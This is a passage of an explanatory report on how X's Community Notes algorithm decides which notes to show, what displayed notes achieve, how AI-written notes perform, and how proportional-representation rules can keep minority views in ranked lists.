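In a simple example without the penalties, the global average is 0.3 and every rater has an intercept of zero. The raters form two camps, one with a factor of +1 and the other with a factor of −1.

All 90 raters at +1 find note P helpful, and all 10 at −1 find it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings perfectly if 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, which gives a note factor of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0.2. That intercept is too low for X to show note P, even though 90 per cent of raters find it helpful. In each camp, 80 per cent of raters find note Q helpful, so the best prediction for both camps is 0.8. The model makes that prediction with a note factor of 0 and a note intercept of 0.5, which is high enough for X to show the note.

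| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings at +1 | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings at −1 | 0% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result under Birdwatch's 84 per cent rule | Shown | Hidden |
| Result under the bridging rule | Hidden | Shown |

In this example, the note intercept is always the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.3, whatever the size of the camps, so Community Notes shows a note only if the two rates average at least 70 per cent. Very strong support in one camp can therefore make up for weaker support in the other. A note that everyone in one camp and 40 per cent of the other camp find helpful just qualifies, while a note with 65 per cent support in both camps scores only 0.35 and stays hidden. Remesh, which uses the lower of the two rates, and Polis, which multiplies them, would both rank the second note higher.

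### What the penalties change

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model attributes support to viewpoint wherever it can. If only the +1 camp has rated a note, and everyone there found it helpful, the note's intercept and factor have to add up to about 0.7. Any split between them would fit the ratings equally well, but the total penalty is smallest when the intercept is about 0.12 and the factor about 0.58. However many more people in that camp rate the note helpful, its intercept will not reach 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

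The penalties also make notes wait for more ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, the current code scales the intercept penalty so that it has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that find the note no better than average. If a note has k ratings, and they exceed what the model predicts from the raters' leniency and viewpoints by r̄ on average, then

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 9)

For note Q, r̄ is 0.5. If its raters are split evenly between the camps, its intercept is only 0.26 with ten ratings, reaches 0.40 with 36, and is 0.46 with a hundred. If 90 of the hundred raters belonged to one camp, the model could attribute part of the support to that camp's viewpoint. The intercept would then be barely above 0.40, assuming the code scales the factor penalty in the same way.

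Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte re-created the main model and found 529,847 notes that passed its other checks but fell short of the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them would have reached it if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69 per cent had received no ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

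Laprevotte suggests using X's past decisions as precedents instead. A note qualifies if it has at least as much support in each camp as each of five notes that X has already published, and no more opposition. The rule also checks the number of raters in each camp and requires a margin of safety against opposition. In a replay of data from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen raters, and 86 per cent of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 91 per cent for the notes X had published. The wait for ratings therefore holds back many good notes, though publishing the added notes would slightly lower the average quality.

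### Further models and checks

The software has always fitted the model more than once. In the 2022 version, it used the first fit to give every note a provisional label, then checked how often each rater's early ratings matched those labels. It dropped raters who matched less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and fitted the model again to the remaining ratings. These exclusions removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

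X has since added more models. Its documentation, Community Notes (2025), describes a Core model for places where the programme is well established, an Expansion model for newer ones and separate models for particular topics. They all apply the same formula to different sets of ratings. The topic models skip the filter on raters, because it would leave them with too little data. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) also mentions models for raters whom X groups by region, country or language. In November 2025, X added the Gaussian scorer, which runs after the Core model has scored a note and can approve it with fewer ratings.

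A note also has to pass several checks. The table lists those in Laprevotte's paper and X's documentation, and some from *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which members of X's team co-wrote.

| Check | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limit on the note factor | Blocks notes with a factor of 0.5 or more in either direction, such as note P |
| Minimum margin | Requires enough more helpful than unhelpful ratings |
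| "Incorrect" tags | Raises the threshold, or blocks the note, if many raters unexpectedly mark it as incorrect |
| Rejection by both camps | Labels a note "not helpful" if neither camp's approval exceeds 40 per cent and the two rates average 30 per cent or less |
| Clique detection | Looks for groups of accounts that rate together |
| Flip prediction | Estimates whether a note's label is likely to change |
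| Stabilisation period | Gives a provisionally helpful note time to collect more ratings |

The check for rejection by both camps catches notes that the intercept misses, but it needs at least three raters from each camp. In the two-camp example, a note with approval rates of 40 and 20 per cent has an intercept of zero, so the formula alone would leave it needing more ratings.

In Laprevotte's re-creation of the Core model, only 59 per cent of the notes that X published met both the 0.40 threshold and the limit on the note factor. Other models approved some of the rest, but the re-creation also only approximates X's code.

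### Comparison with majority voting

May's theorem applies to the choice between showing and hiding a note, so any rule other than majority voting violates at least one of its axioms. Community Notes satisfies anonymity only if a person's ballot includes everything they have ever rated, in which case two raters could swap their entire histories without changing the result. But if one of note P's 90 supporters and one of its 10 opponents swapped their ratings of that note alone, its intercept would rise from 0.20 to 0.24, even though support would stay at 90 per cent. This is because a changed rating in the small camp moves the intercept nine times as far as one in the large camp. If four of the ten opponents changed their ratings, the note would appear.

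Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that raters count too equally. Once the model has allowed for their viewpoints, a careful rater has no more influence on a note's score than a careless one. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality, much as a committee looking for the right answer would give its best judges more weight. The filter on raters already does this crudely by giving some people no weight. Frequent raters also have more influence over the model as a whole. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active tenth of raters supplied 61.5 per cent of all ratings.

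Community Notes is not neutral between showing and hiding a note, because a note stays hidden by default. Baxter and colleagues defend this default by arguing that if readers on one side find a correct note unfair, it may inform nobody and may make those readers lose trust in the whole system.

Positive responsiveness also fails, since extra support can hide a note. Suppose again that there are no penalties, and that 20 raters at +0.5 and 20 at +1 have rated a note. If 15 of those at +0.5 and 16 of those at +1 found it helpful, the note has a factor of 0.1 and an intercept of 0.40, so it appears. If two more raters at +1 then change their ratings to "helpful", the factor rises to 0.3 and the intercept falls to 0.30, so the note is hidden. Support now rises more steeply with viewpoint, which lowers the model's estimate for a neutral rater.

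Laprevotte points out that a "helpful" rating from a lenient rater can also lower a note's score. If the model already predicts a rating of 0.7 from someone who likes most notes, a "helpful" exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, which can drop a note from just above the 0.40 threshold to below it. Laprevotte's rule avoids both problems as long as the estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoints stay fixed.

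Community Notes also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because whether a note is shown depends on how people rated other notes. Note P's opponents form a camp only because of their other ratings. If those ratings had put 50 of the 100 raters at +1 and 50 at −1, with five of P's opponents on each side, the note would have had 90 per cent support in both camps and an intercept of 0.6. A majority vote would need only the ratings of note P, but identifying which raters usually disagree requires their ratings of other notes.

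### A second line of disagreement

The model describes each person's viewpoint with a single number, called a factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor using about 124,000 ratings from the pilot, but it barely improved the predictions. They expected to add more factors as the programme grew, but X's models still use one. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by fitting a two-factor model to X's public data from June 2026, which contained 212.9 million usable ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes.

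The fitted factors come without labels, so Andreou and Sirivianos interpreted them by looking at where notes on different topics fell along each axis. On the first axis, notes about immigration, elections and climate tended to be far from the centre, and notes about scams and cryptocurrency closer to it. They interpreted this axis as left versus right. An earlier study of 13 countries had found that X's own factor aligns with independent measures of left and right. On the second axis, notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the centre on average, while notes about immigration were close to it. They interpreted this axis as trust in institutions such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics.

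To check whether the second axis was real, researchers hid 2 per cent of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of factors predicted the hidden ratings.

| Factors per rater and note | Error on hidden ratings (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second factor clearly helps, and the third adds almost nothing. These figures come from a smaller July release, with 55.7 million usable ratings, because X had withdrawn the June data before the three-factor test was complete. The second factor had produced a similar gain on the June ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings, a two-factor model still divided the variation evenly between its axes but predicted nothing. Better prediction of hidden ratings is therefore good evidence that an axis is real, but the size of the axis is not.

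To test whether the second axis reflected only the subjects of the notes, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. Adding the second factor cut the prediction error from 0.33 to 0.27 for COVID and from 0.35 to 0.28 for Ukraine, a larger improvement than the first factor made. The second factor therefore captures some difference between raters that carries over from one topic to another. But it correlated only weakly (0.26) with the axis they had interpreted as trust in institutions, so the test doesn't show that this difference is trust.

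Notes that divide raters on the second axis are also much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos looked at the fifth that divided raters least along political lines. Within this group, X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes that also divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most on that axis. The minimum matters because notes that are divisive on the second axis attract fewer ratings. Without it, the corresponding shares are 45.8 and 2.7 per cent.

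Adding a second factor to the model would not get these notes shown under the current rule. In the example of the two political camps, suppose half of each camp trusts institutions, and that all the trusting raters find a note helpful but only 20 per cent of the distrusting ones do. Support is then 60 per cent in both camps, so a one-factor model gives the note a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3. A two-factor model adds a second note factor of 0.4, which captures the division over trust, but the intercept is still 0.3 and the note stays hidden.

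The real data show the same pattern. As disagreement on the second axis grew, the average note intercept fell from 0.79 to 0.58 in the one-factor model and from 0.80 to 0.56 in the two-factor model. The one-factor model cannot distinguish a note that one side of the second axis strongly supports from a note that everybody finds mediocre. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should treat these differently, and accept that some of the hidden notes may just be less helpful. The present rule would become stricter if it required agreement across both axes, and more permissive if it accepted agreement across either one.

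The evidence that a second axis exists is stronger than the evidence about what it represents. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct measure of anyone's politics or trust in institutions, and using mostly English keywords, they could assign only 21 per cent of the notes to a topic. Part of the second axis may reflect raters' regions, languages or leniency. They refitted only the basic model, not X's full set of models and checks. Their version applies the penalties without the scaling that Laprevotte describes, so they compare notes only with one another, not with the 0.40 threshold.

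### Languages with few raters

A rule that needs ratings from both camps could also fail where there are few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten language groups by alphabet and accent marks, a rough guide to language. X had published 7.8 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes, but the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. They therefore recalculated each language's publication rate as if its notes had the same mix of rating counts as all notes.

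| Language group | Share published | Share after adjusting for rating counts |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |

After the adjustment, only Hindi remains below the overall rate. The Greek figure is uncertain (95 per cent interval 9.96 to 13.50), but it shows no sign that the rule itself disadvantages Greek notes. The adjustment is imperfect because a note gets more readers, and so more ratings, once it is published. None of the 149 published Greek notes was approved because of X's models for particular groups of raters.

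Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in these languages and suggest that machine translation could let other people rate the notes. They advise against lowering the threshold for small languages, because a coordinated group would be easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community.

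## What has Community Notes achieved, and what has it missed?

Once X shows a note under a misleading post, people repost that post much less. But X never shows about nine in ten of the notes that contributors propose, and by the time the others appear, the posts have, on average, already had more than half of their views. The programme's overall effect is therefore much smaller than the effect of a note once it is shown.

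### What a displayed note does to a post

In X's own randomised test, people who saw notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25 to 34 per cent less often than a control group. The test measured individual decisions, so it missed the reposts by followers that a user may also prevent by not sharing a post.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts that attracted a proposed note between March and June 2023 to measure those effects. X showed a note under 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes X never showed. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts in the hours before its note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the gap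 between the post and its synthetic control over the next 48 hours. To check the method, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as they should have.

After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts than its control, 44.1 per cent fewer likes, 21.9 per cent fewer replies and 13.5 per cent fewer views. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6, 13.3, 6.9 and 5.5 per cent. The average post would have reached 2,234 reposts without a note, and about three-quarters of those came before the note appeared.

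| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The table doesn't prove that speed alone causes the difference, because posts that get quick notes may also differ from the others in other ways. Posts in the slowest group gained 13.6 per cent more views than their controls, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts. Notes reduced later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1 per cent and of left-leaning posts by 41.8 per cent, although earlier research had suggested that notes would work less well on the right.

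*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) used a different method, comparing the change in reposts after a note with the change in similar posts without one. It estimated that notes reduced reposts by 62 per cent on average, and that notes displayed by the second hour would have prevented 53.1 per cent of all reposts. Slaughter and colleagues found the estimates roughly comparable for the months that both studies cover. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites another analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay could explain the difference, because a late note can halve the reposts that follow it and still barely change the total.

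A weakness of Slaughter and colleagues' design is that the notes on its comparison posts failed to win agreement, so those posts may have been less misleading to begin with. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the analysis using only comparison posts with high-scoring notes.

Their data also allow a rough estimate for the whole programme. X showed notes under 16.9 per cent of the posts in the sample, and the notes prevented 11.6 per cent of those posts' reposts. If posts with and without notes had been equally popular, the programme would have prevented about 2 per cent of all reposts in the sample. The true figure could be higher if popular posts are more likely to get notes. Some of the posts without a note were probably accurate and didn't need one, but the sample leaves out every misleading post for which nobody proposed a note.

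Notes make authors more likely to delete their posts, but they also lead to angrier and more disgusted replies, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). The review also cites evidence that accounts can gain followers after receiving a note.

### Trust and accuracy

In a 2024 experiment by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, people were better at identifying misleading posts when they saw the notes. Whatever their politics, they also trusted notes more than a bare label such as "Checked by fact-checkers". This may be because notes give reasons, rather than because ordinary users write them. Testing this would require comparing notes with explanations written by professionals.

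The notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. A team including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 notes on the subject and found 97 per cent entirely accurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. But false notes can spread before raters have finished judging them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes one, about a video of a "No Kings" protest, that circulated as a screenshot and led to public accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC.

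Bridging may also have changed the contributors. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after bridging replaced majority voting, and found that both had become less polarised. But it measured polarisation using the algorithm's own estimates of their positions, so this is weak evidence that anyone's opinions changed.

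### Delay and divisive subjects

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. For notes that X showed in early 2025, the median time to qualify was 15 hours and 17 minutes from the original post, and 4 hours and 47 minutes from the note's submission. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone writes a note. These figures exclude notes that never qualified.

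Delays can be longer in a crisis. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that only 10 per cent of a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the agreement the algorithm requires is between political opponents. They estimated users' politics from which members of parliament those users followed, and found that the algorithm's single viewpoint scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In the United States, about 95 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and about 95 per cent of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

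The algorithm therefore works as its designers intended, but this also makes it hard for notes on divisive subjects to qualify. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 12 per cent were displayed, raters rejected 2.8 per cent, and 85.2 per cent remained undecided. For notes about scams and impersonation, the display rate was 39 per cent. Notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks.

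| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The gap doesn't prove that X hid accurate notes, because partisans may write more bad notes during elections. Prominent political accounts also rarely received a visible note. Where somebody had proposed a note, X displayed one on 3 per cent of posts by Elon Musk, its owner, and on under 0.1 per cent of posts by Kamala Harris's campaign. These figures may be too low, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could study only posts that were still online. Users had deleted a third of posts with a displayed note, compared with 15 per cent of posts whose notes had failed.

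### The 2026 midterm test

On 21 October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that X had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of sampled posts that made false claims about the coming US midterm elections (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). Only 13 of the posts carried a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which implies a sample of 188 or 189. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's election tracker listed 27 separate false claims at the time, so many of the posts probably repeated the same claims.

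The test shows that well-known election falsehoods circulated on X with few visible corrections. It can't show how often false posts in general go uncorrected, because NewsGuard did not sample them at random. Some posts may also have received notes later. Most importantly, the published figures don't include how many of the posts had a proposed note, so it is unclear whether notes were missing because nobody wrote them or because raters didn't approve them.

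In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group and prominent critic of X, examined 283 misleading election posts that each had at least one proposed note. The group judged that 229 of them had an accurate and relevant note, but X displayed a note on only 20 of those (The Spokesman-Review, 2024). Even where notes appeared, the posts had 13 times as many views as the notes (CCDH, 2024). In Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, defended the high bar for displaying notes, saying, "It is because of their quality that notes are so effective."

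### Meta's version

In 2025, Meta replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. By September 2026, it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. The opinion piece *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that Meta did not say how many proposed notes had failed, or how many people had seen the posts before their notes appeared.

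Mündges contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million fact-checking labels that Meta applied in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label to matching posts, while each copy of a post needs its own note. But the difference in coverage is real for readers. Unlike a note, a "false" rating from fact-checkers also reduced a post's reach.

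Meta publishes only a page of notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026) collected these every day for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* and found 6,519 notes from the month before the November 2026 midterms. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as political. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Without the failed notes or a sample of false posts, nobody outside Meta can calculate a figure comparable to NewsGuard's.

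In September 2026, Meta began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People can sign up as contributors, but the public cannot see any notes, and professional fact-checking continues for now. Meta has not said what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion from a body that Meta funds to review its moderation, warns that expansion could pose significant human rights risks in repressive countries, during certain elections and in ongoing conflicts.

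### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which X's staff wrote with academic researchers, set out the plan for AI to write notes and people to rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. A new AI writer has to submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks that links work and that the notes are free of abuse and opinion. Its daily quota then depends on the number of its recent notes that were displayed minus the number rejected. If the difference is 10 per cent of its recent notes, it can submit 50 a day, and at 20 per cent it can submit 500.

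X itself runs the largest AI note writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, while its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no human-written proposal. Some people may have held back because an AI note was already there, but the monthly number of human notes stayed fairly stable as AI writing grew.

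X's note-writing software tries to use fewer ratings by predicting which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. It also monitors early ratings and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the software away from posts on which agreement is unlikely.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports a separate evaluation by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. The evaluation used public data from September 2025 to March 2026.

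| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, political subjects | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Displayed, war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Rejected | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

These totals aren't directly comparable, because AI and human writers choose different posts. When raters found an AI note unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one, as when AI notes fact-checked jokes.

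Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of its 1,614 notes, 13 per cent were displayed, compared with 18 per cent of human notes on the same posts. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so most of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received 22.

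Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 10 points higher than human notes, and right-leaning raters about 1 point higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again scored slightly higher. The difference in how many AI and human notes reached display was not statistically significant.

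People still decide which notes appear, but X now has much more influence over which notes they can choose from. According to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), the six AI writers that dominate the programme all belong to X. However, the code for X's writer is published, and the writer gets its posts through the same public interface as everyone else's.

### Too little agreement or too few ratings?

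A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to qualify, and Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. The algorithm has too few ratings to find agreement on these notes, so writing them better would not help unless more people also rated them.

In Purnell's figures, disagreement appears to be a larger obstacle than a lack of ratings. Of 22,499 undecided AI notes, 7,040 lacked ratings, and X's filter had blocked the rest because their support was one-sided. But as Purnell acknowledges, support can look one-sided because only one camp has rated the note so far. Some of the blocked notes may therefore also need more ratings from the other camp.

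Purnell projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 notes with too few ratings would be displayed if enough people rated them. This assumes that they would do as well as notes that already have a verdict, which is optimistic because raters may have skipped them for a reason. Laprevotte estimated a much lower share, about a third, for notes that had fallen short of the main threshold.

On elections, the requirement for agreement matters more, although wording and the choice of post may matter too. AI notes on politics were displayed almost as often as AI notes in general, while human notes on politics were displayed much less often than other human notes. Neutral wording might therefore persuade some raters who would reject an angrier version of the same correction.

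Community Notes does not always work. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website were evidence that officials had rigged the count. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. Both people and AI programs proposed notes, but DiResta reports that none qualified to be shown.

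X could display more notes like these by lowering the threshold, but would risk losing the cross-party trust that the threshold is meant to protect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead suggest using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd. The crowd already benefits from fact-checkers' work. In the United States, X displayed 21.3 per cent of notes that cited a professional fact-check, well above the average for all notes.

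## How can minority views keep a place in a ranked list?

Suppose 60 of a site's 100 users approve the same ten comments on an article, and the other 40 approve ten different ones. If the site has room to highlight ten comments and picks those with the most approvals, all ten will be the majority's. A proportional choice would highlight six of the majority's comments and four of the minority's.

Bridging doesn't help here because no comment has support in both camps. Remesh's score, for example, would be zero for all twenty comments. But a list has room for several comments, so each group can have some that it likes even if the groups agree on nothing.

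### A minimum guarantee

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard for such lists, called justified representation (JR). For a list of k comments and n users, the definition has three parts:

- A group of users is cohesive if all its members approve at least one comment in common.
- It is large enough to claim a place if it has at least n/k members, because k places shared equally among n users come to one place for every n/k of them. In the example, n/k is ten.
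- It is represented if at least one member approves at least one comment on the list.

A list satisfies justified representation (JR) if it represents every cohesive group that is large enough. The ten most approved comments do not satisfy JR because they leave out 40 users who agree with one another. Replacing one of the ten with a comment that those 40 users like is enough to satisfy it.

JR is a weak requirement. A list with nine comments for the 40 and one for the 60 would also pass. If the users were split into groups of nine or fewer, and no two groups approved any of the same comments, even a list of ten comments that nobody liked would pass. JR is also easy to check. For each comment left out, the site counts the supporters who approve nothing on the list, and the list fails only if a count reaches ten.

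Aziz and colleagues prove that picking the most approved comments can violate JR whenever there are three or more places. They also give a simple procedure that never violates it. The site picks the comment with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats this with the remaining users. Suppose ten users all approved the same comment, but the procedure picked nothing that any of them approved. Their shared comment would have had at least ten remaining supporters in every round, so each comment picked must also have had at least ten. Ten rounds would then have set aside all hundred users, including these ten, which contradicts the assumption that they were left with nothing.

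The procedure is designed to give every voter something, which can leave large groups with too few places. In an example from the same paper, 98 of 100 voters approve A and B, one approves C and one approves D. With three places to fill, the procedure picks A or B, then C and D, so two voters get two of the three places.

### More places for larger groups

Extended justified representation (EJR), also from Aziz and colleagues, gives larger groups a stronger guarantee. If at least ℓ × n/k users all approve the same ℓ comments, at least one of those users must approve at least ℓ comments on the list. In the opening example, the group of 60 users is six times n/k and the group of 40 is four times n/k, so EJR allows only a split of six comments for the larger group and four for the smaller.

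| Places for the 60 and the 40 | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | Violated | Violated |
| 9 and 1 | Satisfied | Violated |
| 6 and 4 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, always satisfies EJR. A user who approves j comments on a list gives it 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j points, and the list with the most points wins. If the 60 users have six places and the 40 have four, giving the 60 a seventh would add 60/7, or about 8.6 points, but taking a place from the 40 would subtract 40/4, or 10. Finding the highest-scoring list can be very slow. A faster version also satisfies EJR. It starts with any list and keeps making swaps that raise the score by at least a set amount.

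Brill and Peters (2023) identify two weaknesses of EJR in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*. First, no known method can quickly check every list for violations. This makes it impractical to measure how often a rule violates EJR in real data, according to *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026). Second, EJR guarantees little to groups whose members almost agree.

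Brill and Peters therefore propose a stronger condition, EJR+. If at least ℓ × n/k users all approve one comment that the list leaves out, at least one of them must approve ℓ comments that it includes. Unlike EJR, this applies even if the users do not all approve the same ℓ comments. Suppose the 40 like only four comments between them. Each approves three of the four, and a different ten reject each comment. A list with three of these comments and seven for the 60 satisfies EJR, because no 30 of the 40 users share three comments. It violates EJR+, because the missing comment has 30 supporters, each of whom approves only two of the comments on the list. Only a list with all four comments satisfies EJR+.

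Proportional approval voting satisfies EJR+ too, and a program can check the condition quickly by going through the excluded comments one at a time.

### When readers may stop anywhere

A list can have the right mix overall and still put all the minority's comments at the bottom, where few people will read them. Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Rankings*, therefore ask for every top segment of a ranking to be fair, whatever its length. In their example, 50 per cent of people approve one set of a hundred items, 30 per cent a second set and 20 per cent a third. Ranking the items by number of approvals puts the first set on top, so the other half of the population finds nothing it likes in the first hundred.

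One approach defines what a group can fairly demand from the top of a ranking. If a group makes up a quarter of the users and its members all approve the same three comments, it can demand one comment in the top four, two in the top eight and three in the top twelve. The ranking meets each demand if the group's members approve, on average, that many comments in that part of the list.

No ranking can always meet every group's demand. Suppose six users vote on three comments, A, B and C. One user approves only A, one only B and one only C, while the other three approve A and B, B and C, and A and C. Half the users approve C, so they can demand an average of one approved comment each in the top two. If the ranking is A, B, C, two of these three users approve one of the top two comments and the third approves neither, for an average of 2/3. Since the pattern of votes is the same for all three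 comments, the supporters of whichever comment is ranked last always fall short in this way.

A practical method is to build the list from the top with a step-by-step version of Thiele's rule, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. A user's vote has full weight until the list includes a comment they approve, then half weight, then a third, and so on. In the opening example, the 60 get the top place and the 40 get the second, because by then the 60 users' votes count for only 30. The top five places split three to two and the top ten split six to four. But the method can violate even JR when the list has six or more places.

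Sometimes a guarantee can be met for a list of any given length but not for all the top segments of one ranking at once. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) discusses an example for voters who submit rankings. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) instead shares out pairwise comparisons among voters. If 60 users rank five posts in one order and 40 rank them in the opposite order, Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking. Under the paper's strongest condition, six of the ten pairs would follow the majority's order and four the minority's.

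A live question session adds another complication, because questions leave the list once the speaker has answered them. *Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (2021) shows that reducing the weight of users whose questions have already been answered isn't enough. Before the first answer, this method just ranks by approvals, so a majority can still fill the top of the list.

### What representation costs

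Platforms usually want their highlighted comments to be popular, civil or good at bridging divides, as well as representative. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) study lists that have the highest total score among those that satisfy JR. They define the price of JR as the best total score without the requirement divided by the best total score with it. A price of 1 means that requiring JR does not lower the best total score.

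If a list's score is its number of approvals, the unrestricted list in the opening example scores 600, about 1.03 times the nine-to-one list's 580. Giving the 40 their full four places would reduce the score to 520, and the unrestricted list's score would be about 1.15 times that.

The loss in total score can be much larger. Revel and colleagues give an example with two camps of six people and three places to fill. Each camp has one comment that all its members approve and nobody else does. One person from each camp also approves the same three other comments, which nobody else approves. A bridging score based on the lower of the two camps' approval rates gives those three comments 1/6 each and the camps' favourites zero. Ranking by this score therefore fills the list with comments that only two of the twelve people approve. JR requires both camps' favourites, which leaves room for just one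 of the bridging comments and cuts the total score to a third.

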